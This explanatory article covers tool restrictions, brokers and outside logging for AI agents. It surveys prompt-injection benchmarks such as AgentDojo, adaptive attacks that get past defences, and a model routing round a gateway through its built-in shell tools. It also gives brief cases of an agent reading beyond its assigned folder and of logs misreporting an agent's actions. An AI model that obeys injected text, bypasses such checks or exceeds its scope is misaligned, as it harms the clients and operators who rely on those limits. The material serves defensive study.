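# Restricted and monitored tool access for AI agents, with logs held by an outside party

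## AI agents, tool calls and how restrictions are tested

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using other software, for example to read files, query databases, send emails or run code. A language model can only produce text, so it takes each of these actions through a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments. The harness is the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually logs what happened. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its conduct.

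Operators restrict an agent's tool calls because the model makes mistakes and strangers can influence it through the documents and web pages it reads. They log the calls so that someone can later establish what the agent did. But if only the operator holds the log, a client, an insurer or a court has to trust the operator's account. In some designs, an outside party therefore holds the log or a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

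### The path of a tool call

A law firm might give an agent the single job of reading one case's folder, summarising it, and emailing documents from it to the firm's outside counsel. When a lawyer types the request, the agent follows a loop that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, and similar systems.

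The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its stored memory, the session history, a description of each available tool and the lawyer's request. The model then produces an output. If the output is a tool call, the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments, executes the call and appends the result to a running list of messages, which goes back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps. The lawyer then gets a final message and, depending on the configuration, may see little of the tool calls made along the way.

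The model never contacts the mail server directly, so other software can always block a tool call. But the result of each call is added to the same list of messages as the lawyer's request, so a sentence in a case document reaches the model in much the same form as an instruction from its user. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mix trusted and untrusted text in this way.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes MCP as an open interface for discovering and calling tools. Public MCP repositories held 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026).

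The table shows the path of the email to outside counsel, from the model to the mail service and back. It includes a broker, a component outside the agent that checks each call and carries it out with its own credentials. Many simpler systems have no broker.

| Stage | What can stop or change the call | What can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness lists the tools for the model | The harness leaves out tools that the task does not need | Harness log |
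| Model writes the call | The model may decline, but nothing compels it to | Harness log |
| Harness parses the call | A rule rejects the tool or an argument such as the recipient; a person withholds approval | Harness log |
| Broker receives the call | The broker refuses, or withholds the mail credential | Broker's own log |
| Call crosses the network | A filter on egress (outgoing traffic) blocks the destination | Network log |
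| Mail service acts | The service rejects what the account has no right to do | The service's record of the message |
| Result returns to the agent | The broker or harness removes suspect text before the model reads it | Log of whichever component handled it |

The model's own refusal is the least dependable of these. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios and found refusal rates from 38% to 100%; the most expensive model refused half. The mail service's record is especially valuable because the harness did not write it and so cannot omit the email from it.

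### Four kinds of failure

Even with one folder and one recipient, the case agent can fail in four different ways, and a mechanism that deals with one may do nothing about another.

The simplest case is an honest mistake, such as an agent emailing the right lawyer but attaching a draft that contains a partner's private notes. The agent had permission for every call it made, so a rule about recipients would not stop the email.

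An agent can also act outside its assigned scope without an attacker's involvement. For example, it might come across a reference to another client's related dispute, open that client's folder to write a fuller summary, and read material its task didn't cover. A rule that limits the agent to reading one folder prevents this, whatever the agent's reason.

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. A case folder is an obvious place for it because some of the contents come from the opposing party. One of that party's exhibits could contain a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to forward the whole folder to another address.

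Finally, the harness or the operator may misreport what the agent did. The log might show two attachments for an email that carried five, perhaps because of a bug, or the operator might delete the entry before the client asks to see it. Limits on the agent's tool calls can't prevent either problem, so the client needs a record written by an outside party.

In Agents of Chaos, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to subvert live agents that had access to email, files and a command line. Kodathala classed seven of the project's eleven case studies as failures of identity or authorization, in which the agent trusted a message, document or other agent and took an action that no authorized person had requested. Two more were exhaustion of resources, and two had nothing to do with authorization. Because the cases come from one project and Kodathala was evaluating his own authorization gateway,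 the proportion is at best suggestive of how common such failures are among known cases.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Most restrictions on agents apply ideas from 1970s computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. For the case agent, that means permission to read one folder and email one address, but not to delete anything, browse the web or open another client's files. Reading needs limits as much as writing does, so Surapani and colleagues require authorization even for low-risk reads. Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent use its permissions well, so the agent could still send the email with the partner's private notes.

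A limit needs a component to enforce it, which security engineers call a reference monitor. The monitor must check every call, be impossible for anything it controls to alter, and be small enough for people to verify that it works. Surapani and colleagues apply the first requirement to agents, arguing for an access decision at each tool call instead of one broad credential that the operator grants at the start and never reviews.

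Agents in current use fall short of these requirements. Kodathala connected two agent harnesses to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The gateway itself was sound, but the model bypassed it by using those tools for the sensitive action. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controls access to files runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who gains control of the text-processing code is well placed to tamper with the access controls. Size is harder to test by experiment, but it affects whether a reviewer can verify a guard. A reviewer can confirm that a rule comparing a recipient with a list of addresses is correct by reading it, but nobody can verify a large language model that way, however well it performs as a guard.

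### How AgentDojo measures a restriction

An operator who adds a restriction wants to know how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks. For prompt injection, the benchmark most commonly used to measure both is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024). It covers little of the other three kinds of failure.

AgentDojo simulates four environments with 74 tools between them: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent receives 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file. The benchmark also defines injection tasks (27 in the first version), each an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read while doing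 the user task. This gave 629 test cases in the first version. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs in version 1.2.1, with the whole increase in the office environment.

Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the state of the simulated environment before and after it. For user tasks, the code also checks the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

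The tests use three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task; AgentDojo also requires that it do so without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so the last two measures need not add up to 100%.

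Attack success and task completion rates should be quoted together, because a model too weak to do the user's tasks often cannot do the attacker's either. In the original results, as reprinted in *CorrGRPO* (2026), attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases and against Command-R+ in under 1%. But Command-R+ completed only a quarter of the user tasks with no attacker present, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

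Defences need the same reading. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compiled these figures for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Spotlighting: mark tool results as data | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
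| Classifier that detects injections | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter: choose the tools before reading any data | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer: a second model rewrites each tool result | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The classifier and the tool filter stop about the same share of attacks, but an agent with the classifier completes little more than half as many ordinary tasks as one with the filter. The filter's effect on ordinary tasks is less certain than it appears from the table. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed the built-in defences from AgentDojo's published logs on 76 tasks and put benign utility at 67.1% without a defence and 69.7% with the filter. The filter therefore shows no loss of useful work against this baseline, compared with a ten-point loss against the table's. The 95% interval for the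 undefended 67.1% runs from 56.6% to 77.6%, so 76 tasks are too few to settle a difference of a few points.

The filter's success is also partly due to the choice of tasks. Many user tasks in AgentDojo only require reading, while the attacker needs to write or send, so an agent given only reading tools cannot carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The case agent falls into this group because it must both read documents from an opponent and send email.

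Researchers have found several flaws in the scoring since 2024. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found attacks that overwrote data the user's task needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so that no agent could have completed it. They also found a check that failed the agent for sending an extra message even when the correct one had arrived. After their fixes, utility under attack for an undefended GPT-4o rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an error that makes agents look safer than they are. Sometimes an injected call executes before the data it was meant to steal is available, and the benchmark records no attack. An agent can also score low on attack success because it fails to act. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but in the transcripts it often put off payments whose details were incomplete.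 The experimenters had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could measure its resistance to attacks.

### Does AgentDojo still separate models and defences?

The benchmark's original fixed attacks no longer distinguish between the current leading models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which scored between 0.0% and 2.2% on a single attempt. A defence can therefore lower these models' scores by at most 2.2 percentage points.

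On the same tasks, models still differ in how well they resist attacks when the attacker's goal changes. *On Task, Off Track* also tested near-target attacks, which aim at a wrong outcome close to the one the user requested. (For the case agent, this could mean attaching the wrong version of a contract to the right email.) Success rates across the seven models ranged from 3.4% against Claude Opus 5 to 16.4% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and with three attempts the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol reached 32.4%. The spread is wider when the attacker is persistent. In *SecPO* (2026), a program generated new attack texts from earlier ones, with up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases, and succeeded in 11.3% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models ran with different amounts of reasoning, which may explain some of that gap. For each model, half of the successful attacks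 cost less than $1.50.

On older models, defences still differ measurably in how well they stop the fixed attacks. *Kairos* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and measured an attack success rate of 47.0% without a defence (82.7% benign utility), 9.5% with an injection detector (40.1%) and 2.7% with its own system (85.1%). These comparisons are useful for judging mechanisms that work independently of the model, but they are a poor guide to how much protection a mechanism would add to a model that already ignores the fixed attacks.

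AgentDojo's user tasks have also become rather easy. *AgentDyn* (2026), a successor with more open-ended tasks, found that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo and 53.4% on the new set. Every defence added to GPT-4o reduced its utility considerably on the new set, including some that had seemed to reduce it very little on AgentDojo.

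### What a score of zero proves

Suppose an operator tries 300 attacks on a restricted agent and none succeeds. If each attack had an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. An agent that fails against one attack in a hundred would pass the operator's test about one time in twenty, and an attacker who could plant 100 such documents would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, the operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

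Published tests are often much smaller. *CT0* (2026) includes a guard made of fixed text patterns that let through 0 of 64 attacks, which leaves an upper bound of nearly 5% on the attack success rate. (The guarded agent also finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, against 42 for the unguarded one.) The 5% bound is too low, because the 64 trials used the same two attacks on 32 tasks, and trials that share an attack are not independent. AgentDojo's 949 pairs have the same weakness, because they combine 97 user tasks with 35 attacker goals, and testers often use one wording for the attack throughout. If all 949 pairs were independent and no attack succeeded, the bound would be 0.3%. If success depended entirely on the attacker's goal, there would in effect be only 35 trials, and the bound would be about 8%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, but the score alone is not enough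 to determine it.

The number of attempts also matters, because a language model may respond differently to the same text each time. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported results for five injection tasks tested on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% with 25 attempts at each task.

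The bound applies only to the kinds of attack that were tried, however many trials are run. In the same work, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against that model on one set of office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked their own sanitizer, which scored 0.0% in the table above. In the Slack environment, they used first disguised injections and then a model that knew the defence and kept revising its text, and 30% of the attacks got through. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated this kind of search and ran it against ten defences. They concluded that testing with fixed attacks often overstates protection, although some defences that constrain the agent's actions held up.

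An attack's success also depends on where the text is placed. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical attack text either in a tool's result or in its description. Moving the text from the result to the description raised the success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the move reversed which model was more vulnerable. The usual test, on tool results, understated most models' vulnerability only slightly, by a median of 1.4 percentage points, but that test alone could not show which models were the exceptions.

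Large public contests come closer to real conditions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. *Bounded Agents* puts the attack success rates at between 0.5% and 8.5%, depending on the model. A model with a 0.5% rate would resist all the attacks in a test of 300 such attempts about 22% of the time.

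These limits matter most for defences that rely on the model, or on a second model, to recognise an attack. If the case agent's mail service only accepts outside counsel as a recipient, a reviewer can confirm the rule by reading it, and an injection can't get email sent to anyone else, however it is worded. The operator would still have to test what the rule doesn't restrict, such as which documents the agent sends to outside counsel.

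## Allowlists and limits on arguments

An allowlist lists the actions an agent may take and forbids all others. The rule that the case agent may email only outside counsel is an allowlist with one address. A list of forbidden actions protects less, because nobody can foresee every harmful tool call, whereas a lawyer can usually say what a single task requires.

### Four levels of restriction

The simplest restriction is to hide tools from the model. If the harness omits the file-deletion tool from the prompt, the model is less likely to try to delete files.

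A model can still write the name of a tool that nobody has shown it. It may invent the name or copy it from an injected instruction. The operator therefore also needs a component outside the model that checks every call against the allowlist and rejects calls to tools that aren't on it.

Both of these measures check only the tool's name. The case agent needs an email tool, and once that tool is on the list, the agent can email anyone. Argument checks close this gap by setting conditions on the values in the call, such as the recipient of an email, the path of a file or the amount of a payment.

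Some calls are harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. For example, a task may require one email to counsel, but sending forty copies would be a fault. A rule can set a budget for a tool or require one step before another, but the component enforcing it must then keep track of earlier calls. This is difficult when a call fails, since a mail server timeout, for instance, may leave it unclear whether the email was sent. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reserves one use from the budget before the call, returns it if the tool confirms that nothing happened, and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) is stricter about a user's confirmation, which covers one attempt whether or not it succeeds. In one airline test, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent silently tried again. The system refused the second attempt because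 there was no new confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a human.

### A policy for the case agent

A policy for the case agent needs only two rules and a default:

```
Refuse every call unless a rule below allows it.

Allow read_file   if the resolved path is inside /cases/2417/

Allow send_email  if to = counsel@marlowe.example
                  and cc and bcc are empty
                  and every attachment is inside /cases/2417/
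                  and the agent has sent no email during this task
```

A rule that checked only the "to" field would let the agent copy in a stranger. The policy checks the resolved path because `/cases/2417/../2418/` starts with the right folder but leads to another client's. The table compares this policy with a plain list of the two tool names.

| Call | List of tool names | Full policy |
|---|---|---|
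| `read_file` on an exhibit in `/cases/2417/` | Allows | Allows: the path is inside the folder |
| `delete_file` on the same exhibit | Refuses | Refuses: no rule mentions this tool |
| `send_email` to `archive@rival.example` with the whole folder attached | Allows | Refuses: the recipient is not counsel |
| `send_email` to counsel with a draft that contains a partner's private notes | Allows | Allows: every condition holds |

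Only the full policy stops the email to the rival address, which an injection might produce. The email with the partner's notes gets past both policies, because nothing in the call distinguishes the draft from the final version. The firm could fix this by keeping private drafts in a different folder, so that the two versions can be distinguished by path. A drawback of the budget is that if the agent noticed its mistake and tried to send counsel the right version, the policy would block the email, and a person would have to send it.

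### Telling the model which tools it may use

An operator could instead put the allowlist in the prompt and ask the model to obey it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with a proxy that enforces the list. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool was labelled with a domain, such as payments or analytics, and each agent's role entitled it to one domain. When an agent asked for its tools, the proxy returned only those with the right label, and checked the label again at each call.

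Uppala wrote 200 requests that tempted the agent to use a tool from another domain. Equal numbers asked for the forbidden operation outright, implied it, claimed special authority, or put a harmless step first. In the unfiltered condition, the model saw the tools of both domains without guidance. In the prompted condition, it also saw a list of the tools it was allowed to call and an instruction to call no others. In the filtered condition, the proxy removed the other domain's tools. The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorized tool.

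| Model | Unfiltered | Prompted (95% interval) | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% (30.5–43.9%) | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% (1.8–7.7%) | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% (7.4–16.9%) | 0.0% |

The prompt helped some models far more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was most susceptible to claims of authority. Without the prompt, it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those cases, including one in which a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue a refund. The prompt reduced that to 22%. Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt, so a different wording might work better.

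The rates also depend on an unusual setting, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. A model that would otherwise have refused or asked a question had to pick a tool, and the most suitable one was forbidden. In a separate test, the models were free to call no tool, and the permitted tools could not satisfy any of the 100 requests. With the prompted list, Haiku made no call in 99 of them, so its 11.5% is probably much higher than an operator would see in ordinary use. Llama made no call in only 13, so the forced choice does not fully explain its errors.

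The 0% in the last column follows from how the proxy works. The test counts calls to tools outside the agent's domain, and the proxy neither shows those tools to the model nor carries out calls to them. The count must therefore be zero for any model and any wording, provided that the labels are right and the agent has no other route to the tools. (The agents that Kodathala tested did have another route, through their built-in shell and file tools.) Uppala also assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the agents' roles or tampered with the tool registry, and that the agent can't pass work to another agent with wider permissions. The test result alone, zero in 200, would leave an upper bound of about 1.5% for each model.

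For the same reason, the zero result doesn't cover harmful arguments to permitted tools. A payments agent behind this proxy could still refund the wrong customer. The filter also doesn't stop a model from using a permitted tool pointlessly. With the filter on, Llama still called a tool on 71 of the 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy.

The proxy added little delay, taking a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list, and it denied no authorized call in 140 ordinary requests per model. Compared with the prompt alone, success on those requests rose from 77.9% to 82.1% for Llama but fell from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen. Haiku completed under 20% in every condition, so its results are of little use for judging the proxy's effect on task completion.

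### What argument checks and budgets add

Li and colleagues tested how many unauthorized calls get past a check on tool names. They assembled 285 such calls from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which also covers attacks on an agent's stored memory. They then added restrictions one at a time. Checking tool names stopped 31 calls. Checking where the arguments came from stopped another 23, checking the stage of the task another 113, and imposing a budget another 113, which left five that got through.

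Li and colleagues deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls to the set, which may make the stage and budget rules look more important than they are. Among the 59 calls that did not depend on those two rules, checking tool names stopped about half, and checking arguments stopped most of the rest. The five that got through all came from one banking task. The user's own request in that task gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so no rule based on the request could catch them.

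A test of the complete system gives more direct evidence that argument checks help. With Llama-3.3-70B on ASB, attacks succeeded in 45.4% of cases without a defence and in 5.1% with ToolFence. When Li and colleagues removed only the argument checks, the rate rose to 24.0%. The share of user tasks completed under attack hardly changed (44.3% with the checks and 45.0% without).

### Who writes the rules

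A person can write the case agent's policy in a few minutes because its task never changes. Writing one for a general office assistant is harder, because one request may require an email and the next may forbid it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy broad enough for every task is too broad to stop attacks, and that a policy written for one task is too narrow for others. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), in its review of Progent, objects that hand-written rules can also contain mistakes.

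Alternatively, a language model can write the rules before it reads any untrusted text, when an attacker who controls only documents and web pages has had no chance to influence it. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's calls against the rules, so the model's judgement matters only when it writes the rules.

Progent gives a model the user's request and the list of tools, and the model writes a policy for that request. A program checks each tool call against the rules that forbid calls, then against the rules that allow them, and refuses any call that matches neither. It tells the agent why it refused a call so that the agent can try another way.

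The request may not contain everything the policy needs. If the lawyer asks the agent to write to "the counsel named in the engagement letter", the address is unknown until the agent has read the letter. Progent therefore lets the model revise the policy after a tool call. The model first decides whether the call could justify a revision, without seeing its result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker may have written part of that result, so a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

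*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that it allows nothing the old one refused. Any other revision needs approval. If the policy already allowed email to any address, restricting it to the one in the letter would pass automatically. If the policy allowed only that address, adding a second recipient because an exhibit asked for one would need approval. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

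ToolFence also starts from the user's request, but its rules can state where each argument must come from. A model reads the request and a reviewed description of each tool, but not descriptions supplied by third parties. For each permitted tool, it writes a budget and a condition on every argument. A sensitive argument must either exactly match a value in the request or a trusted record, or come from a specified field in the result of a specified earlier call. Arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a greeting, are unrestricted. The case agent's policy could therefore accept an address from the engagement letter and reject one from an exhibit.

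If the agent needs a tool that the policy left out, ToolFence passes the proposed call to a second model for review. If the reviewer approves, the program adds a limited permission, the agent makes the call again, and the program checks it as usual. On ASB with Llama-3.3-70B, turning this review off left attack success almost unchanged, at 4.8%, but cut the tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. The first draft of a policy evidently leaves out many steps the task requires.

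NOMOS works from an organisation's written policy, which applies to every request. A program splits the document into clauses. A model reads each clause five times and proposes rules, choosing their conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared. Another program repairs or rejects rules that cannot work, and a majority vote removes proposals that appeared in only a few of the five readings. While the agent runs, the enforcing code relies on facts from tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores anything the agent claims. For AgentDojo's bank, this process produced three rules: pay only recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history, set only passwords that the user supplied, and make no change that the user didn't request.

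### Attack success and useful work

The table gives AgentDojo results first without and then with each of the three systems. Progent's utility figures come from its second version, as Yu and colleagues cite them.

| Test | Agent model | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| ToolFence, by Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
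| ToolFence, by Li and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5% → 0.0% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Progent on banking only, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS on banking, by Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS on travel | Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS on the office suite | Gemma 4 26B | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
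| NOMOS on Slack | Gemma 4 26B | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. Its 1.0% attack success rate therefore depends on how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules, and doesn't test the solver's guarantee. The initial policy, without revisions, reduced attack success to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism* warns that an injected tool result could lead the revision step to relax the rules. The solver detects such a change, but someone must then refuse it. Only 6% of revisions needed a decision, so a human could plausibly make those decisions.

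In the rerun's banking tests, sixteen attacks got past Progent because the requests did not name the recipient's account. The policy generated from each request therefore could not restrict the payment to that account, and it allowed the attacker's account number. Twelve of the attacks exploited two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and the other to pay the bill in a named file. The other four involved refunds.

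NOMOS stopped all 16, because its rule about recipients doesn't depend on how the user phrases the request. But it also refused the legitimate payment for the bill in the file, since that account number appeared nowhere else. Yu and colleagues were comparing their own product with a rival, and had revised their banking policy after seeing it block ordinary tasks. With only 16 banking tasks, the 8.3-point difference in benign utility between the two systems could be due to chance.

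The same rule explains the collapse on Slack. Ordinary Slack tasks often ask the agent to fetch a link a colleague posted or to message someone it has just read about. A rule that accepts only targets the user named cannot distinguish these actions from an attack. It would interfere only slightly with the case agent's work if the lawyer typed counsel's address, but severely if the lawyer usually wrote "send this to whoever is handling the appeal".

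NOMOS's 0.0% on banking leaves out some payments that injected text caused. In 8 of the 288 attacked cases, the agent sent money to someone already in the transaction history because the injection had asked for a payment. The policy permits such payments, and AgentDojo doesn't count them because the money did not reach the attacker. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, they occurred in 11 of 140 cases and totaled $41,250. Yu and colleagues also describe, but did not test, an attack in which the attacker first sends the user a small payment to appear in the history as a known contact.

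ToolFence's zeros come from tests against six fixed styles of attack. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread the attacker's text over several records, ToolFence reduced attack success against Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining successful attacks to their reviewing model, which approved overly broad permissions when scattered records made a malicious step look like a necessary part of the task. Letting the reviewing model expand permissions keeps the agent useful, but it also lets an attacker try to gain permissions by misleading that model.

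### Errors in generated rules

Code that enforces rules will enforce faulty ones too, so Yu and colleagues counted the faults. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow a company's policy. The model proposed 79 rules from the airline's policy, of which 36.7% had structural defects, and 53 from the retailer's, of which 13.2% did. After repairs, merging of duplicates and the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

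Some of the faulty rules would have stopped all work. The retailer's policy requires agents to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. Other rules required the customer's approval to look up a flight, or tested an argument that the tool doesn't have. In a separate trial, Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks, and 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never work. A larger commercial model made the same kinds of errors. One of its rules would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

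A rule that never applies is harder to notice, because the agent keeps working. In three AgentDojo environments, the compiler attached a condition on an argument called `recipient` to tools that have no such argument. The email tool, for example, uses `recipients`. The condition never applied, and on Slack, attacks succeeded in 14.3% of cases. Fixing it reduced that rate to zero but also cut benign utility from 57.1% to 14.3%, which means that much of the earlier utility had depended on the condition not being enforced.

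A rule can also be well formed but misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded sessions from an unrestricted agent. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in sessions that ended well. An operator with old logs can run the same check before turning a policy on.

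Replay missed an error in one airline rule, which blocked all changes to basic-economy bookings even though the policy lets those customers upgrade their cabin. The 16 rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand contained the same mistake.

Even with these faults, the compiled rules made agents follow company policy far more closely when no attacker was present, a situation AgentDojo hardly tests. Among calls that changed a booking or other record, NOMOS cut the share that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline agents and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail agents. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS but completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%, though that gain could be due to chance. Just over half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. NOMOS gives no warning when it misses a clause, so an operator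 has to compare the finished rules with the original document.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Every policy so far restricts one agent. Suppose the law firm also lets the case agent save its summary in a shared folder, and a second agent uses that folder to write the firm's newsletter and emails it to subscribers. Although the case agent can't email subscribers and the newsletter agent can't open case files, together they can send a client's confidential information to thousands of people without breaking either policy.

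Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for such combinations before anyone switches the agents on. The method places every resource on a tree, with the organisation at the root and departments, teams and individual resources on successive levels. The distance between two resources depends on the depth *D* of the smallest branch that contains both:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

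*F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. If two resources have only the whole organisation in common, *D* is 0 and the distance is *F*/2. If they share a division one level down, the distance is *F*/8. Each further shared level divides the distance by four.

One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For a shared resource, the strength of the link is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The security team sets a threshold and keeps the links at or above it. The team then follows chains of these links and treats each agent as if it had the permissions of every agent it can reach.

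A group of agents fails the test if an agent that can approve access may influence the agent that will use it, if an agent that wants access may influence the one that approves it, or if a chain of influence may connect areas that the organisation has decided to keep apart, such as finance and production systems.

In Parisel's example of the second situation, a requesting agent in finance writes a market-risk report and submits evidence to a review queue. An approving agent reads that queue and an engineering deployment policy, then decides whether to release something the requester wants. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the requester supply the evidence for a decision about its own access. The report and the deployment policy are the most distant pair, at 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. That equals the example's threshold, so the link counts and the group fails.

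The theory comes with no experiment. It is deliberately cautious, because a link means that influence is possible, not that data has moved, so a large organisation could get many warnings about harmless pairs. Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger. The case agent and the newsletter agent might work in the same department, which would put their resources close together on the tree and perhaps leave the link below the threshold. The firm could lower the threshold and review more links, or have the case agent save its summaries in the case folder, which the newsletter agent cannot read.

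## Brokers that hold credentials and carry out calls

An agent that is only allowed to email outside counsel can bypass that rule if it can log in to the mail server itself. A broker prevents this by keeping the mail account's credential (the password, key or token that gives access to it) and sending permitted emails at the agent's request.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a full design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. The design is a reference architecture with sample configurations for operators to adapt. It has not been field tested, and Podala Narasimha did not measure attack success or delay. The steps below apply the design to the case agent's email, with some details from AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, which covers the gateway sold by Amazon's cloud business.

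### One email through a broker

The case agent has finished its summary and calls `send_email` with counsel's address and one attachment. The broker then takes seven steps.

1. It identifies the agent and the user. The harness presents one credential that proves which agent is calling and another that shows which lawyer made the request. This keeps other programs on the network from sending email through the broker, and lets the broker treat a partner's request differently from a trainee's.

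2. It looks for a grant, a permission from the firm's authorization server that covers this email. A sentence in an exhibit claiming that the lawyer has approved something is not a grant, so it has no effect here.

3. It passes the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy engine, a program that compares them with the operator's rules. This is where rules about recipients and file paths take effect, and where an email to the rival address would stop. In AWS's engine, a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it, and a call that matches no rule fails.

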